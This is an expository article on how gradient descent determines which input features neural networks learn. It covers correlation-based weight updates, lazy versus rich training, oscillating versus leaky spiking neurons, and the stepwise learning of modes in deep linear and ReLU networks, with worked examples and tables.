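# How gradient training decides which input features a neural network learns

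## What a gradient step does to a unit's input weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of sound, and produces an output, such as a label. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. After many such changes, the network responds to some properties of its input and ignores others. The size and sign of these changes determine which properties it responds to, without anyone picking them by hand, so an explanation has to start with one change to one weight.

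A feature is a property of the input that a network may respond to. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) defines a feature more exactly as any function that turns an input into a single number marking the presence or absence of some attribute. The brightness of one pixel and the interval between two pulses are both features. Training sets often contain several features that would each be enough to predict the labels, and the examples alone don't determine which one the network should use. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one solution among several that fit the training data equally well. Two examples are spectral bias, the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones, and simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest predictive features. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that both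 concern the order in which networks learn, and that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

### The update as a correlation

Networks consist of units. A unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds the products to get the summed input z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and outputs a fixed function of z. A linear unit outputs z itself. The common ReLU unit outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

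The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training set. Squared loss, for instance, is half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then subtracts η times that derivative from the weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to compute these derivatives for every weight in a layered network. A weight affects the loss only by way of its unit's summed input, and a small change in wᵢ changes z by xᵢ times as much. On a single example the derivative for wᵢ is therefore δ·xᵢ, where δ, the error signal, is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Over the whole training set the step is

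Δwᵢ = −η × average of (δ × xᵢ).

A negative δ means that a larger summed input would have lowered the loss. So wᵢ grows if xᵢ tends to be positive on examples where the unit should have been more active and negative where it should have been less active. The average product of δ and xᵢ is like a correlation, but without subtracting the means or dividing by the standard deviations. Because the update reverses the sign of this product, it shifts the unit's weights towards inputs that correlate with −δ.

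The missing corrections matter even for a single linear unit with two inputs, both weights at zero, trained with squared loss on four examples.

| Example | Target | Input 1 | Input 2 | Target × input 1 | Target × input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | | | 1 | 0.5 |

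When the weights are zero, the output is 0 for every example, so the error signal (output minus target) is minus the target. The bottom row, (1, 0.5), is therefore the weight update before it is multiplied by the learning rate. Input 1 always equals the target, so its weight changes twice as much as the weight of input 2, which equals the target three-quarters of the time. If an input matched the target only half the time, its weight would not change.

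Multiplying input 2 by four makes its values +4, +4, +4, −4. It predicts the target as well as before, but its average product rises to 2 and the update becomes (1, 2). The inputs' effects on the output differ even more than their weights do, because the larger weight multiplies the larger input. After one step, input 2 moves the output by 8η and input 1 by η.

This head start does not last. Suppose the weight on the enlarged input 2 has reached 0.125, the best value it could have on its own, while the weight on input 1 is still near zero. The outputs are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and the residuals (target minus output) are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The average product of the residual with input 2 is 0, and with input 1 it is 0.75. The weight on input 1 then grows, and the weight on input 2 shrinks toward zero. If the steps are small enough, training ends at weights (1, 0) whatever the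 scale, because input 1 alone fits all four targets.

In a linear unit, then, scale affects which features are learned first, but the data determine the final weights. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in trained models in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with two features and separately controlled how reliably each indicated the label (its predictivity) and how easily a model could extract it (its availability, which they raised by scaling the feature up, among other ways). Linear models were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bias the model towards the more available feature, and deep nonlinear networks could prefer that feature even when it predicted the label less well. The first gradient step is a poor guide to the end state of such networks, and the reason must lie in what happens to the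 hidden units.

Hidden units have no targets, so a hidden unit's error signal comes from the units it feeds. Each of those units' error signals is multiplied by the connecting weight, and the sum is multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. This computation is called backpropagation because it runs from the last layer back to the first. Two hidden units with identical weights would always receive identical updates, so training starts from small random weights.

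For example, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, and these inputs fed six hidden units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six units mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another coded for generation, and a third coded for the branch of the family. The inputs did not explicitly encode any of these features. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

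The correlation picture is almost exact when the starting weights are very small. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks in this setting. A hidden unit with tiny weights adds almost nothing to the output, so the residual depends only on units that have already grown. Each tiny unit turns, independently of the rest, towards a direction in which its own output has a large average product with the residual (its "utility"), and it turns much faster than it grows. Eventually one unit grows large enough to change the residual, the loss drops sharply, and the remaining units adjust to the new residual. The paper proves that this account becomes exact for one simple class, diagonal linear networks, as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is still no general proof.

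### Three derivatives

Papers on feature learning use the word "gradient" for several quantities, and three of them are easy to confuse.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's summed input is the unit's error signal. It shows whether the unit should have been more or less active on this example, and how much a small change in its input would have affected the loss.

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called its state, from one time step to the next. The derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier state measures how much a small change to the earlier state would change the later one, and computing it doesn't require a target.

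The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. It measures how sensitive the network currently is to each input. Averaging the gradient's outer product with itself over the data gives a matrix that shows which input directions the network uses.

The four-example unit shows how error signals, which drive learning, differ from the input gradient, which reflects what the unit has learned. The unit is linear, so its input gradient is its weights. Before the first step, every error signal has size 1 and the input gradient is (0, 0). At the end of training, every error signal is zero and the input gradient is (1, 0).

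### Rich and lazy training

The correlation rule holds at every step, but it doesn't determine how far the weights move in total. Simon, Kunin and colleagues illustrate this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) by repeating a small 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to copy a "teacher" network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. Between runs, they change only a constant that multiplies the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units' weights grow considerably and gather around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls.

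This is mostly because the multiplier determines how much a given change in the weights shifts the output. With the large multiplier, a tiny change in the weights shifts the output as far as the task requires, but with the small one the weights must change much more to produce the same shift, and the hidden units change direction in the process.

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little during training that the network's output is practically a linear function of the weight changes. Training combines a fixed set of features in new proportions, and that set depends on the architecture and the random starting weights. A matrix called the neural tangent kernel then governs the whole course of learning. In the rich regime, the internal features themselves change to suit the task.

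The size of the starting weights also matters, in addition to the output multiplier. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) associates large starting weights with lazy training and small ones with rich training. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) found the same division in a linear recurrent network trained to accumulate its input over time. They found that small starting weights let training build a new slow pattern into the recurrent connections, whereas large ones left the internal dynamics roughly unchanged.

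Lazy networks can still perform well, and plenty of training falls between the lazy and rich extremes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning is more varied than a two-way split allows. The split is still useful for locating a network's inductive bias. A lazy network's bias is present from the start, and one can in principle calculate it before training, whereas a rich network's bias develops during training.

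### Frequencies

Features of sounds, time series and smooth functions are often conveniently listed by frequency. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of sine and cosine waves, called Fourier components. Each has a frequency (how often it swings per unit of time or distance) and an amplitude (how strongly it swings). The function sin(x) + sin(2x) has two components of equal amplitude, the second with twice the frequency of the first. To find how much of a given wave a function contains, one multiplies the two together and averages the result, which is the same kind of average product as in the weight update. The product of two waves of different frequency averages to zero over full periods of both, so each component can be measured separately. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two uses of the word "frequency". The frequency of an input describes how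 quickly its values change, for example in brightness from one pixel of an image to the next. The response frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as the input's values change. A uniformly grey image contains only frequency zero, but a network whose output flips when one of its pixels darkens slightly has a high response frequency at that image.

### Gradients through time

In a recurrent network, the loss may arise long after the input that matters. Rumelhart and colleagues handled this with backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as one layer of a deep network, with the same weights in every layer. They ran backpropagation through the stack and averaged the derivatives over the copies of each weight. This requires storing every unit's output at every step.

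On its way back, the error signal passes through one state-to-state derivative per time step, and these multiply. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, study the simplest case, a state h that is a single number and follows the rule

new h = λ × old h + input.

Each step contributes a factor λ, so the derivative over 50 steps is λ⁵⁰, which is about 0.005 for λ = 0.9, 0.6 for λ = 0.99 and 117 for λ = 1.1. At λ = 0.9, an input 50 steps before the loss therefore has about one two-hundredth of the influence on the weight update that an equal input at the last step has. This shrinking is called vanishing gradients, and the corresponding growth is called exploding gradients. When the state contains many numbers, the factors are matrices, and the gradient shrinks or grows along particular directions. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) points out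 that once the long-range terms have shrunk to nothing, the network cannot learn a correlation between events far apart in time.

Setting λ close to 1 preserves the signal, but Zucchet and Orvieto found that it also makes the state very sensitive to changes in λ. The same λ acts at every step, so a state with a long memory accumulates the effects of a change in λ over many steps. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, their formula for the state's mean squared sensitivity to λ is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³, which is about 260 at λ = 0.9 and about 250,000 at λ = 0.99. A tiny step in λ can then change the output greatly, even though the state remains stable and no gradient explodes in the classical sense.

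For the input weight w of such a unit, which now receives w times an input x, a loss at the final time T gives the derivative

(derivative of the loss by the final state) × sum over k of λᵀ⁻ᵏ × x at time k.

This is the correlation rule with the input's history in place of a single value. The factors λᵀ⁻ᵏ are the unit's impulse response, the trace that one brief input leaves in the state, read backwards from the moment of the loss. *Advancing Spatio-Temporal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks through Adaptation* (Baronig, Ferrand and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to units that communicate in pulses. A unit whose state decays steadily and one whose state oscillates have different impulse responses, so the same input history can push their weights in different directions.

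## One spiking neuron, with and without an internal oscillation

At each time step, a spiking neuron either emits a brief, identical pulse, called a spike, or stays silent, whereas other units send graded numbers. Engineers build low-power chips around spiking neurons because a silent unit uses very little energy. Between spikes, the neuron carries a state, as a recurrent unit does. Baronig and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) compare a neuron whose state only decays with one whose state can also oscillate. They argue that this difference changes which input features the neuron learns.

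### The leaky neuron and the adaptive neuron

The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a single number u, the membrane potential, named after the voltage across the membrane of a biological nerve cell. The input current I is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, and the potential follows

τᵤ × du/dt = −u + I.

Without input, u shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each time τᵤ, typically tens of milliseconds. When u rises past a fixed threshold, the neuron spikes and u resets to zero.

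The adaptive neuron has a second variable c, called the adaptation current:

τᵤ × du/dt = −u + I − c

τ_c × dc/dt = −c + a × u + b × z.

Here z is 1 when the neuron spikes and 0 otherwise. The number a sets how strongly the potential drives the adaptation current, and b sets how much each spike adds to that current. When a and b are both zero, the model is the leaky neuron again.

When a brief input pushes u up, the adaptation current c follows with a lag and pulls u back down. Because c is still positive when u reaches zero, u becomes negative. This drives c down, and u recovers. Solving the two equations shows that the potential oscillates if 4aτᵤτ_c is greater than (τᵤ − τ_c)². Otherwise the damping is too strong, and u returns to zero without oscillating. With τᵤ = 100 ms, τ_c = 300 ms and a = 300, the potential oscillates about 16 times a second, and the oscillations shrink by a factor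 of e every 150 ms. Neuroscientists call cells that oscillate this way resonators and cells that don't integrators.

The b term makes each spike raise c, which makes the next spike less likely. Spikes therefore become less frequent under a steady input. A neuron can have this property without any oscillation, and one of the control experiments below depends on that distinction.

A computer has to simulate these equations in discrete steps. The usual method computes the new c from the old u, which can make the simulation unstable. For τᵤ = 25 ms, τ_c = 60 ms and a = 120, the true oscillation shrinks by 2.8% per millisecond, but with 1 ms steps the simulated one grows without limit, by about 1.1% per millisecond. Baronig and colleagues instead use symplectic Euler, which computes the new c from the new u, and they prove that the simulated neuron is then stable at every frequency up to half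 the sampling rate. This matters for learning because training adjusts a and the time constants along with the weights. In a task on heartbeat recordings, the usual method averaged 87.10% accuracy when they confined a to a narrow range. When they doubled the range, some runs became unstable and the average fell to 70.66%.

### Error signals for a neuron that spikes

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's output. A spiking neuron outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 above it. The slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the threshold, so no error signal would get through.

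The common remedy is the surrogate gradient, for which *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) is a standard reference. The network uses real spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a smooth curve. Baronig and colleagues use a slope that is largest at the threshold and falls off exponentially on either side, so neurons close to the threshold receive a large error signal, whether or not they spiked, and neurons far from it receive almost none.

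Klos and Memmesheimer (2023) point out in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that the result is only an approximation to the true gradient. In a leaky neuron, a tiny change in one weight can make a spike appear in the middle of a trial and abruptly change everything that follows. They use a different neuron model, in which spikes appear and vanish only at the end of a trial, which lets them follow the exact gradient. Their network classified handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy. For the comparison between leaky and adaptive neurons, the approximation matters less than it might seem, because it affects how much error signal reaches the potential at each moment. The equations for u and c determine how the signal then travels back through the neuron's past.

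### The weight gradient as a filtered input

Take a neuron with one input x and one weight θ, and suppose that the loss depends on the potential at a single time T. Raising θ by a small amount ε adds ε × x to the current at every earlier step. Each addition is a small kick to the potential, and after n steps the fraction h(n) of it remains, where h is the impulse response. As long as the neuron doesn't spike in between, the equations are linear, so the remnants of all the kicks simply add up. Multiplying their sum by the error signal δ at time T gives, up to a constant factor,

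derivative of the loss by θ = δ × sum over n of h(n) × x at time T − n.

This is the central equation in Baronig and colleagues' account of what the neurons learn. It correlates the input with the reversed impulse response. For a leaky neuron, the impulse response h(n) is λⁿ, as in the one-number recurrent unit. For an adaptive neuron with the values given earlier, h is very nearly a decaying cosine.

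Suppose both neurons lose 5% per step, and the second also oscillates with a period of 20 steps. The leaky kernel is then 0.95ⁿ, and the oscillating kernel is 0.95ⁿ × cos(2πn/20), where n counts steps back from the moment of the loss. The table gives the sum over all past steps for four inputs.

| Input, n steps before the loss | Leaky kernel | Oscillating kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 20 | 1.0 |
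| Matching cosine, cos(2πn/20) | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Same cosine, shifted by a quarter period | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Same cosine, shifted by half a period | −1.0 | −10.3 |

A constant input adds up under the leaky kernel because every past step counts with the same sign. Under the oscillating kernel, its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The matching cosine input changes sign together with the oscillating kernel, so every product of input and kernel is positive and the contributions add up. Under the leaky kernel, the positive and negative parts of the cosine largely cancel.

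The leaky kernel responds only weakly to rhythm. Even with the best possible alignment, this cosine gives a sum of 3.2, less than a sixth of the sum for a constant input of the same size. The imbalance matters more for spike rates, because a rate can't be negative, so any rhythm in it is added to a positive average. For an input of 1 plus the matching cosine, the sum is 21.0 with the leaky kernel and 11.3 with the oscillating one. For 1 minus the cosine, which is the same rhythm half a period later, the sums are 19.0 and −9.3. If the neuron should have been more active at time T, the leaky neuron's weight grows by about the same amount for both inputs, while the oscillating neuron's weight grows for the first and shrinks for the second.

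Baronig and colleagues illustrate the same effect by feeding the 16 Hz neuron described above a single wave of input, with one rise and one dip. When the wave lined up with the reversed impulse response, the gradient was strongly positive. Shifting the wave by half a period made the gradient negative, and shifting it by three-quarters of a period made the gradient small. The wave's position made little difference for the leaky neuron, because its impulse response is exponential. Moving a brief pattern m steps further into the past multiplies its whole sum by λᵐ, which can shrink the gradient but never change its sign.

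### One filter for the response and the gradient

Multiplied by the weight θ, the sum in the gradient is also the membrane potential at time T (again up to a constant factor). An input that hardly changes a neuron's potential therefore hardly changes its weight either. So when a network of adaptive neurons does well on a timing task, the reason may be that training pushed the weights towards timed features, or that the neurons respond better to timing regardless of training.

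Between spikes, a neuron with several inputs is the linear unit from the previous section, except that each input first passes through the filter h. The filter acts like a change of scale, so a leaky neuron initially learns faster from steady rates, and an oscillating neuron from rhythms that match its own. In a linear unit, this early advantage would not last. It may well last in networks of spiking neurons, which are far from linear, but we can't determine that from the equation for one weight.

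Selective responses exist without any learning. In *Type I and type II neuron models*, Mato and Samengo (2008) used detailed simulations of two nerve cells with fixed parameters, an integrator and a resonator. They drove each with a noisy current that was, on average, just too weak to make it fire, and analysed the input that came before each spike. The integrator fired after upward pushes of no particular duration. The resonator fired most readily after input that went both down and up and had much of its power near the cell's own frequency.

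Baronig and colleagues show the same for their own model neurons. The potential of a leaky neuron rises steadily with the rate of incoming spikes, whereas an adaptive neuron tuned to 60 Hz responds more to three spikes at 60 Hz than to three at 100 Hz. An adaptive neuron can also detect rhythms much slower than the spikes themselves. When the spike rate oscillated between 0 and 200 Hz, an adaptive neuron tuned to 10 Hz responded more strongly to oscillations at 10 Hz than at 7 Hz, while a leaky neuron responded almost equally to both.

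One could separate the two effects by running adaptive neurons as usual in the forward pass but training them with the leaky kernel in the backward pass. Baronig and colleagues report no such experiment, so most of their results reflect the combined effect of the response and the gradient, though a few point to one or the other.

### Telling bursts apart by their timing

Their most direct test is a task in which only timing matters. Ten input neurons fire at a background rate of 50 Hz for 200 ms, and each also emits one burst of about seven spikes. For each class, three particular neurons burst at three fixed times, and the other seven burst at random times. Every neuron bursts exactly once in every sample, so spike counts are almost useless for telling the classes apart. The dataset has 8,000 samples, including 5,600 for training.

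Both networks had one recurrent layer of about 510 neurons and the same number of trainable parameters. With ten classes, the adaptive network misclassified 2.31% of the test samples and the leaky network 6.96%. The leaky network misclassified less than 2% of its training samples.

That last number rules out the simplest explanation, that a leaky network cannot fit the data. The leaky network fit the training data but generalized less well to new samples, which is a difference in inductive bias. The result doesn't show where that bias comes from. A network whose neurons blur timing could fit 5,600 samples partly through chance patterns in the random bursts, and that would reflect a limit on how its neurons respond as much as a limit on its gradients. The leaky network was also right on 93% of new samples in a task that requires timing, so it had learned a good deal about when the bursts came.

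To see which features the networks had learned, Baronig and colleagues generated preferred inputs. They froze a trained network, started from random noise, and adjusted the input over 400 gradient steps to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. They did this for the two classes that the leaky and the adaptive network most often misclassified. The adaptive network's preferred inputs had strong activity close to the times of the bursts that define the class, while the leaky network's had more spread-out activity that matched those times less precisely. For networks trained on spoken digits, the leaky network's preferred inputs had steady rates in certain channels over long stretches, while the adaptive network's had local changes in rate.

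An oscillating neuron would leave ripples in these images even if its weights were random, because the gradient that shapes the images runs back through the same reversed impulse response. The match with the defining bursts is better evidence than the ripples, since the kernel alone contains no information about when those bursts occur.

A control experiment tested adaptation without oscillation. It used another well-known model, in which each spike temporarily raises the neuron's threshold. Under steady input, the neuron fires less and less, as an adaptive neuron does, but its potential never oscillates. A network of these neurons reached 86.53% accuracy on a harder version of the burst task with 20 classes, and its preferred inputs were about as imprecise in time as the leaky network's. Negative feedback from spikes is therefore not enough to produce the sharper images.

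### Speech, heartbeats and springs

The next tests use recorded data. The spoken-digits dataset has about 10,000 recordings of the digits zero to nine in English and German, giving 20 classes. The speech-commands dataset has about 100,000 recordings of 35 words. A model of the inner ear converted the sound in both datasets to spikes. The third task is to label each moment of a heartbeat recording. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Baronig and colleagues took the results in the middle column from an earlier study by Yin, Corradi and Bohté.

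| Task | Leaky | Adaptive threshold, no oscillation | Adaptive, with oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 90.27 | 90.4 | 95.81 |
| Speech commands | 75.23 | 74.2 | 80.44 |
| Heartbeats | 77.8 | 85.9 | 86.88 |

The oscillating network does much better than the leaky one on all three tasks, with nearly the same number of parameters, but some of the figures are less reliable than they look. The spoken-digits dataset has no separate validation set, and Baronig and colleagues got 95.81% by choosing the best point in training by its test score, as earlier studies had done. When they held back a fifth of the training data for that choice, the result was 93.79%. The leaky network's 75.23% on speech commands comes from a single run.

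How much the oscillation itself contributes seems to depend heavily on the task. On speech, an adaptive threshold (middle column) adds almost nothing, though those networks were also smaller. On heartbeats, where the networks were the same size, it provides most of the improvement, and oscillation adds only about one point.

The trained neurons do not provide further support. In a network trained on spoken digits, 87% of the neurons oscillated, most of them at less than 50 Hz. But training started from random values of a and the time constants, and by the condition for oscillation, about 97% of neurons drawn from those ranges oscillate before training begins. The network therefore kept most of its oscillating neurons, and the 87% is not evidence that training created them.

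In another task, the network had to predict the motion of four masses connected by springs. It predicted each next position from the true positions for 250 ms, then from its own predictions for another 250 ms. It never received the velocities, so it had to infer them from the past. Networks of 200 adaptive neurons stayed close to the true motion for much longer than the best leaky network, which had 3,200 neurons. Even without recurrent connections, adaptive networks drifted from the true motion more slowly than leaky networks with recurrent connections. Baronig and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the equations for springs and adaptive neurons, so it is mostly evidence about what the neurons can represent. They also had networks compress recorded speech into the spikes of 16 neurons and reconstruct it. The adaptive networks reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.39,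 compared with 6.90 for the leaky networks.

Baronig and colleagues took networks trained on clean spoken digits and added a constant to every input channel at test time. The adaptive network still got more than 80% right when the constant doubled the average input, while the leaky network fell to 10% at a much smaller offset. No weights change during testing, so the gradient plays no direct part in this difference. It comes from how the neurons respond to a constant input, which in the worked example accumulates to 20 in the leaky neuron's potential but to only 1.0 in the oscillating neuron's, where most of it cancels. Baronig and colleagues suggest that the same cancellation steadies the gradient during training, and they note that their networks needed none of the usual procedures for keeping activity within a fixed range.

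### From one synapse to a network

The gradient analysis covers one input and one error signal at one moment. In training, the loss usually depends on many moments, and the gradient is a sum of many reversed kernels, each ending at a different time. If the error signal were the same at every step, this sum would equal the total input multiplied by the total of the kernel, apart from effects at the ends of the recording. The gradient would then contain no information about timing, for either the oscillating or the leaky neuron. Selectivity for timed patterns therefore depends on the error signal changing over time, which it normally does, if only because the surrogate slope is large when the potential is near the threshold and small otherwise.

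Spikes also interrupt the sum, because each one resets the potential to zero. In a leaky neuron, nothing before the spike affects the later potential, and no gradient flows back past the spike inside the neuron. In an adaptive neuron, the reset doesn't affect c, which carries part of the earlier input past the spike. This is a second advantage of the extra variable, and a slowly decaying c would provide it even without oscillating.

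Recurrent connections are the largest omission. The adaptive neuron consists of two leaky variables, where u drives c up and c drives u down. A network of leaky neurons can form a similar loop through its connections, with one group exciting another that inhibits the first. Baronig and colleagues write that leaky networks depend heavily on such loops to handle rhythmic input, so the single-neuron gradient understates what a leaky network can learn. A network of adaptive neurons seems to need recurrence less. *Co-learning synaptic delays, weights and adaptation in spiking neural networks* uses a version of the adaptive neuron with tighter limits on its parameters. A network of these neurons without recurrent connections scored 77.5% on speech commands, slightly above the recurrent leaky network's 75.23%, and used about a fifth as many parameters.

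### Delays in place of oscillation

Leaky neurons can also detect timing if their connections have delays. Suppose one input neuron fires 8 ms before another. If the connection from the first takes 8 ms longer, both spikes arrive at the same time, and together they can push the receiving neuron over its threshold even if neither could alone. Changing the difference between the delays changes which interval the neuron detects.

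*Learning Delays in Spiking Neural Networks using Dilated Convolutions with Learnable Spacings* (Hammouamri, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier, 2023) trains such delays together with the weights. A delay of a whole number of steps has no useful derivative, so the method spreads each connection over a bell-shaped range of delays during training and uses the gradient to move the centre of the bell. The bell starts wide, so that inputs far back in time can affect the gradient, and narrows during training. At the end, each delay is rounded to a single step.

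Their networks used plain leaky neurons and no recurrent connections. They scored 80.69% on speech commands, against 80.44% for the recurrent adaptive network, and 95.07% on spoken digits. The spoken-digit score also comes from the point in training with the best test score. On the digits, the neurons themselves had almost no memory, since their time constant was 10.05 ms and each time step was 10 ms. The networks therefore related inputs at different times almost entirely through the delays, which were up to 250 ms long. On this evidence, networks can learn timed features about as well with delays as with oscillation.

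In a control experiment from the same study, Hammouamri and colleagues gave each connection a random delay and trained only the weights. The fully connected networks did almost as well as those with trained delays, because each neuron had so many connections that their delays covered the whole range of times. This coverage is enough because, by the correlation rule, the gradient for a delayed connection is the correlation between the error signal and the input at that delay. Each past moment therefore acts like a separate input with its own weight. When they cut each neuron down to ten connections, the random delays left gaps, and training the delays made a clear difference.

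Other evidence suggests that spiking networks can learn from timing under fairly ordinary conditions. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) altered the two speech datasets so that only the timing of spikes carried information, not their number. Models that relied on spike rates fell to chance, but spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients stayed significantly above it, with or without learned delays. Playing the spikes backwards in time sharply reduced the spiking networks' accuracy, and more so for those with delays.

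## A deep linear network that learns input directions one at a time

The correlation rule gives the direction of a single gradient step. To predict which features a network learns first, and how long it takes to reach the next one, we have to add up thousands of steps, which nobody can do exactly for most networks. *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2014) does it for a network with a hidden layer in which every unit is linear.

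A deep linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix U to get the hidden activities, then multiplies those by a second matrix V. The output is VUx, so a single matrix W = VU could compute the same function, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns. Training adjusts U and V separately, and because they multiply each other, the error stays flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly. Saxe and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks show the same pattern in simulations.

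### Splitting the task into modes

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and that each has variance 1. With squared loss, the data then affect training only through one matrix, the input-output correlation. Its entries are the average products of each target with each input, the same averages that appear in the weight update. Take two inputs and two targets:

target 1 = 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

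target 2 = 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂.

The correlation matrix has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). If both inputs rise by 1, both targets rise by 4. If input 1 rises by 1 and input 2 falls by 1, target 1 rises by 1 and target 2 falls by 1. So the task has two independent parts. One multiplies the inputs' shared change by 4, and the other multiplies their difference by 1.

Every matrix splits in this way into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, with a strength s for each pair. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. This split is the singular value decomposition, and the strengths are the singular values. Each pair is a mode, and the rank of the matrix is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

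### Why strong modes come first

Assume for now that the starting weights already line up with these modes. Each mode then has one number a for how strongly U passes it to the hidden layer, and one number b for how strongly V passes it on. Its strength in the network is u = ab, which training should bring to s. The remaining error is s − ab. Backpropagation multiplies this error by b on the way to the first layer, and the correlation rule multiplies it by the hidden activity, which is proportional to a, in the second:

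τ × da/dt = b × (s − ab)

τ × db/dt = a × (s − ab).

These equations describe gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. The time unit τ is one divided by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 it corresponds to 100 steps. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength of the mode follows

τ × du/dt = 2u × (s − u).

While u is small, its growth is about 2s × u. A mode therefore grows in proportion to the strength it already has, and the factor of proportionality is set by its singular value. Growth of this kind is exponential, so for a long time there is almost nothing to see, and then the mode rises quickly and levels off at s. From a starting strength u₀, it reaches half its final strength after

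(τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 4 takes about 1.04τ to reach half its final strength, and the mode with s = 1 takes about 3.45τ. When the strong mode reaches 90% of its final strength, at 1.31τ, the weak mode is still at 1.4%, and both outputs of the example network are close to 2(x₁ + x₂). The network has learned that the targets tend to move together but almost nothing about how they differ. The loss has fallen from 8.5 to slightly above 0.5, and it stays near that level until the weak mode begins to grow rapidly.

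The two-layer network learns its modes in order because it multiplies the weights of its two layers. Without the hidden layer, no second factor multiplies the error, so each mode follows τ × dw/dt = s − w, and all modes reach half strength at the same time, 0.69τ.

The flat stretches occur when training passes near saddle points. If some modes have reached full strength and the others are exactly zero, the gradient is zero, because each a can change only when its b is nonzero, and vice versa. The loss could still fall, so this point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. Training that starts from small weights passes close to one saddle after another and takes a long time to leave each, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

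### What the small starting weights contribute

The table gives the time to half strength, in units of τ, for three starting strengths.

| Starting strength | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | none |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 2.42 |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 5.01 |

With a starting strength of 0.5, the weak mode begins at half its final strength, so the steps disappear. Smaller starting weights lengthen the time between the modes' rises without changing how long each rise takes (about 2.2τ/s from 10% to 90%), so the steps become more distinct.

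Small starting weights also justify the assumption that the weights line up with the modes. Random weights don't line up with the modes at first, but if they are small enough, the layers turn towards the modes early in training, before the output has changed noticeably. Small weights don't justify the assumption that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. That assumption makes the equations solvable, but real inputs violate it.

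As in a single linear unit, the order of learning doesn't affect the end result. It matters if training stops early, because the network will have learned only the strong modes. It can also matter in networks with many solutions that fit the training data, where the features learned first may leave too little error for the network to learn others.

### ReLU networks and attention heads

In a ReLU network, the modes no longer separate, but the all-zero point is still a saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study how a deep network leaves this saddle in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Tiny weights turn first and grow later, as in the two-layer networks of Kunin and colleagues. They settle into an "escape direction" and then grow along it without turning further.

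Bantzis and colleagues prove that along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. The ratio of the first singular value to the second grows at least like the fourth root of the layer's position, so a layer sixteen times deeper has a guarantee only twice as strong. The first few layers can have higher rank, and they give a small dataset for which the first weight matrix has rank two and all later ones have rank one. In linear networks, by contrast, every layer has rank one at the first escape.

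*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* conjectures that after the first escape the network visits further saddles of increasing complexity, and experiments with deep ReLU networks do show several plateaus. Proofs of stepwise learning exist for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists stepwise learning throughout training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

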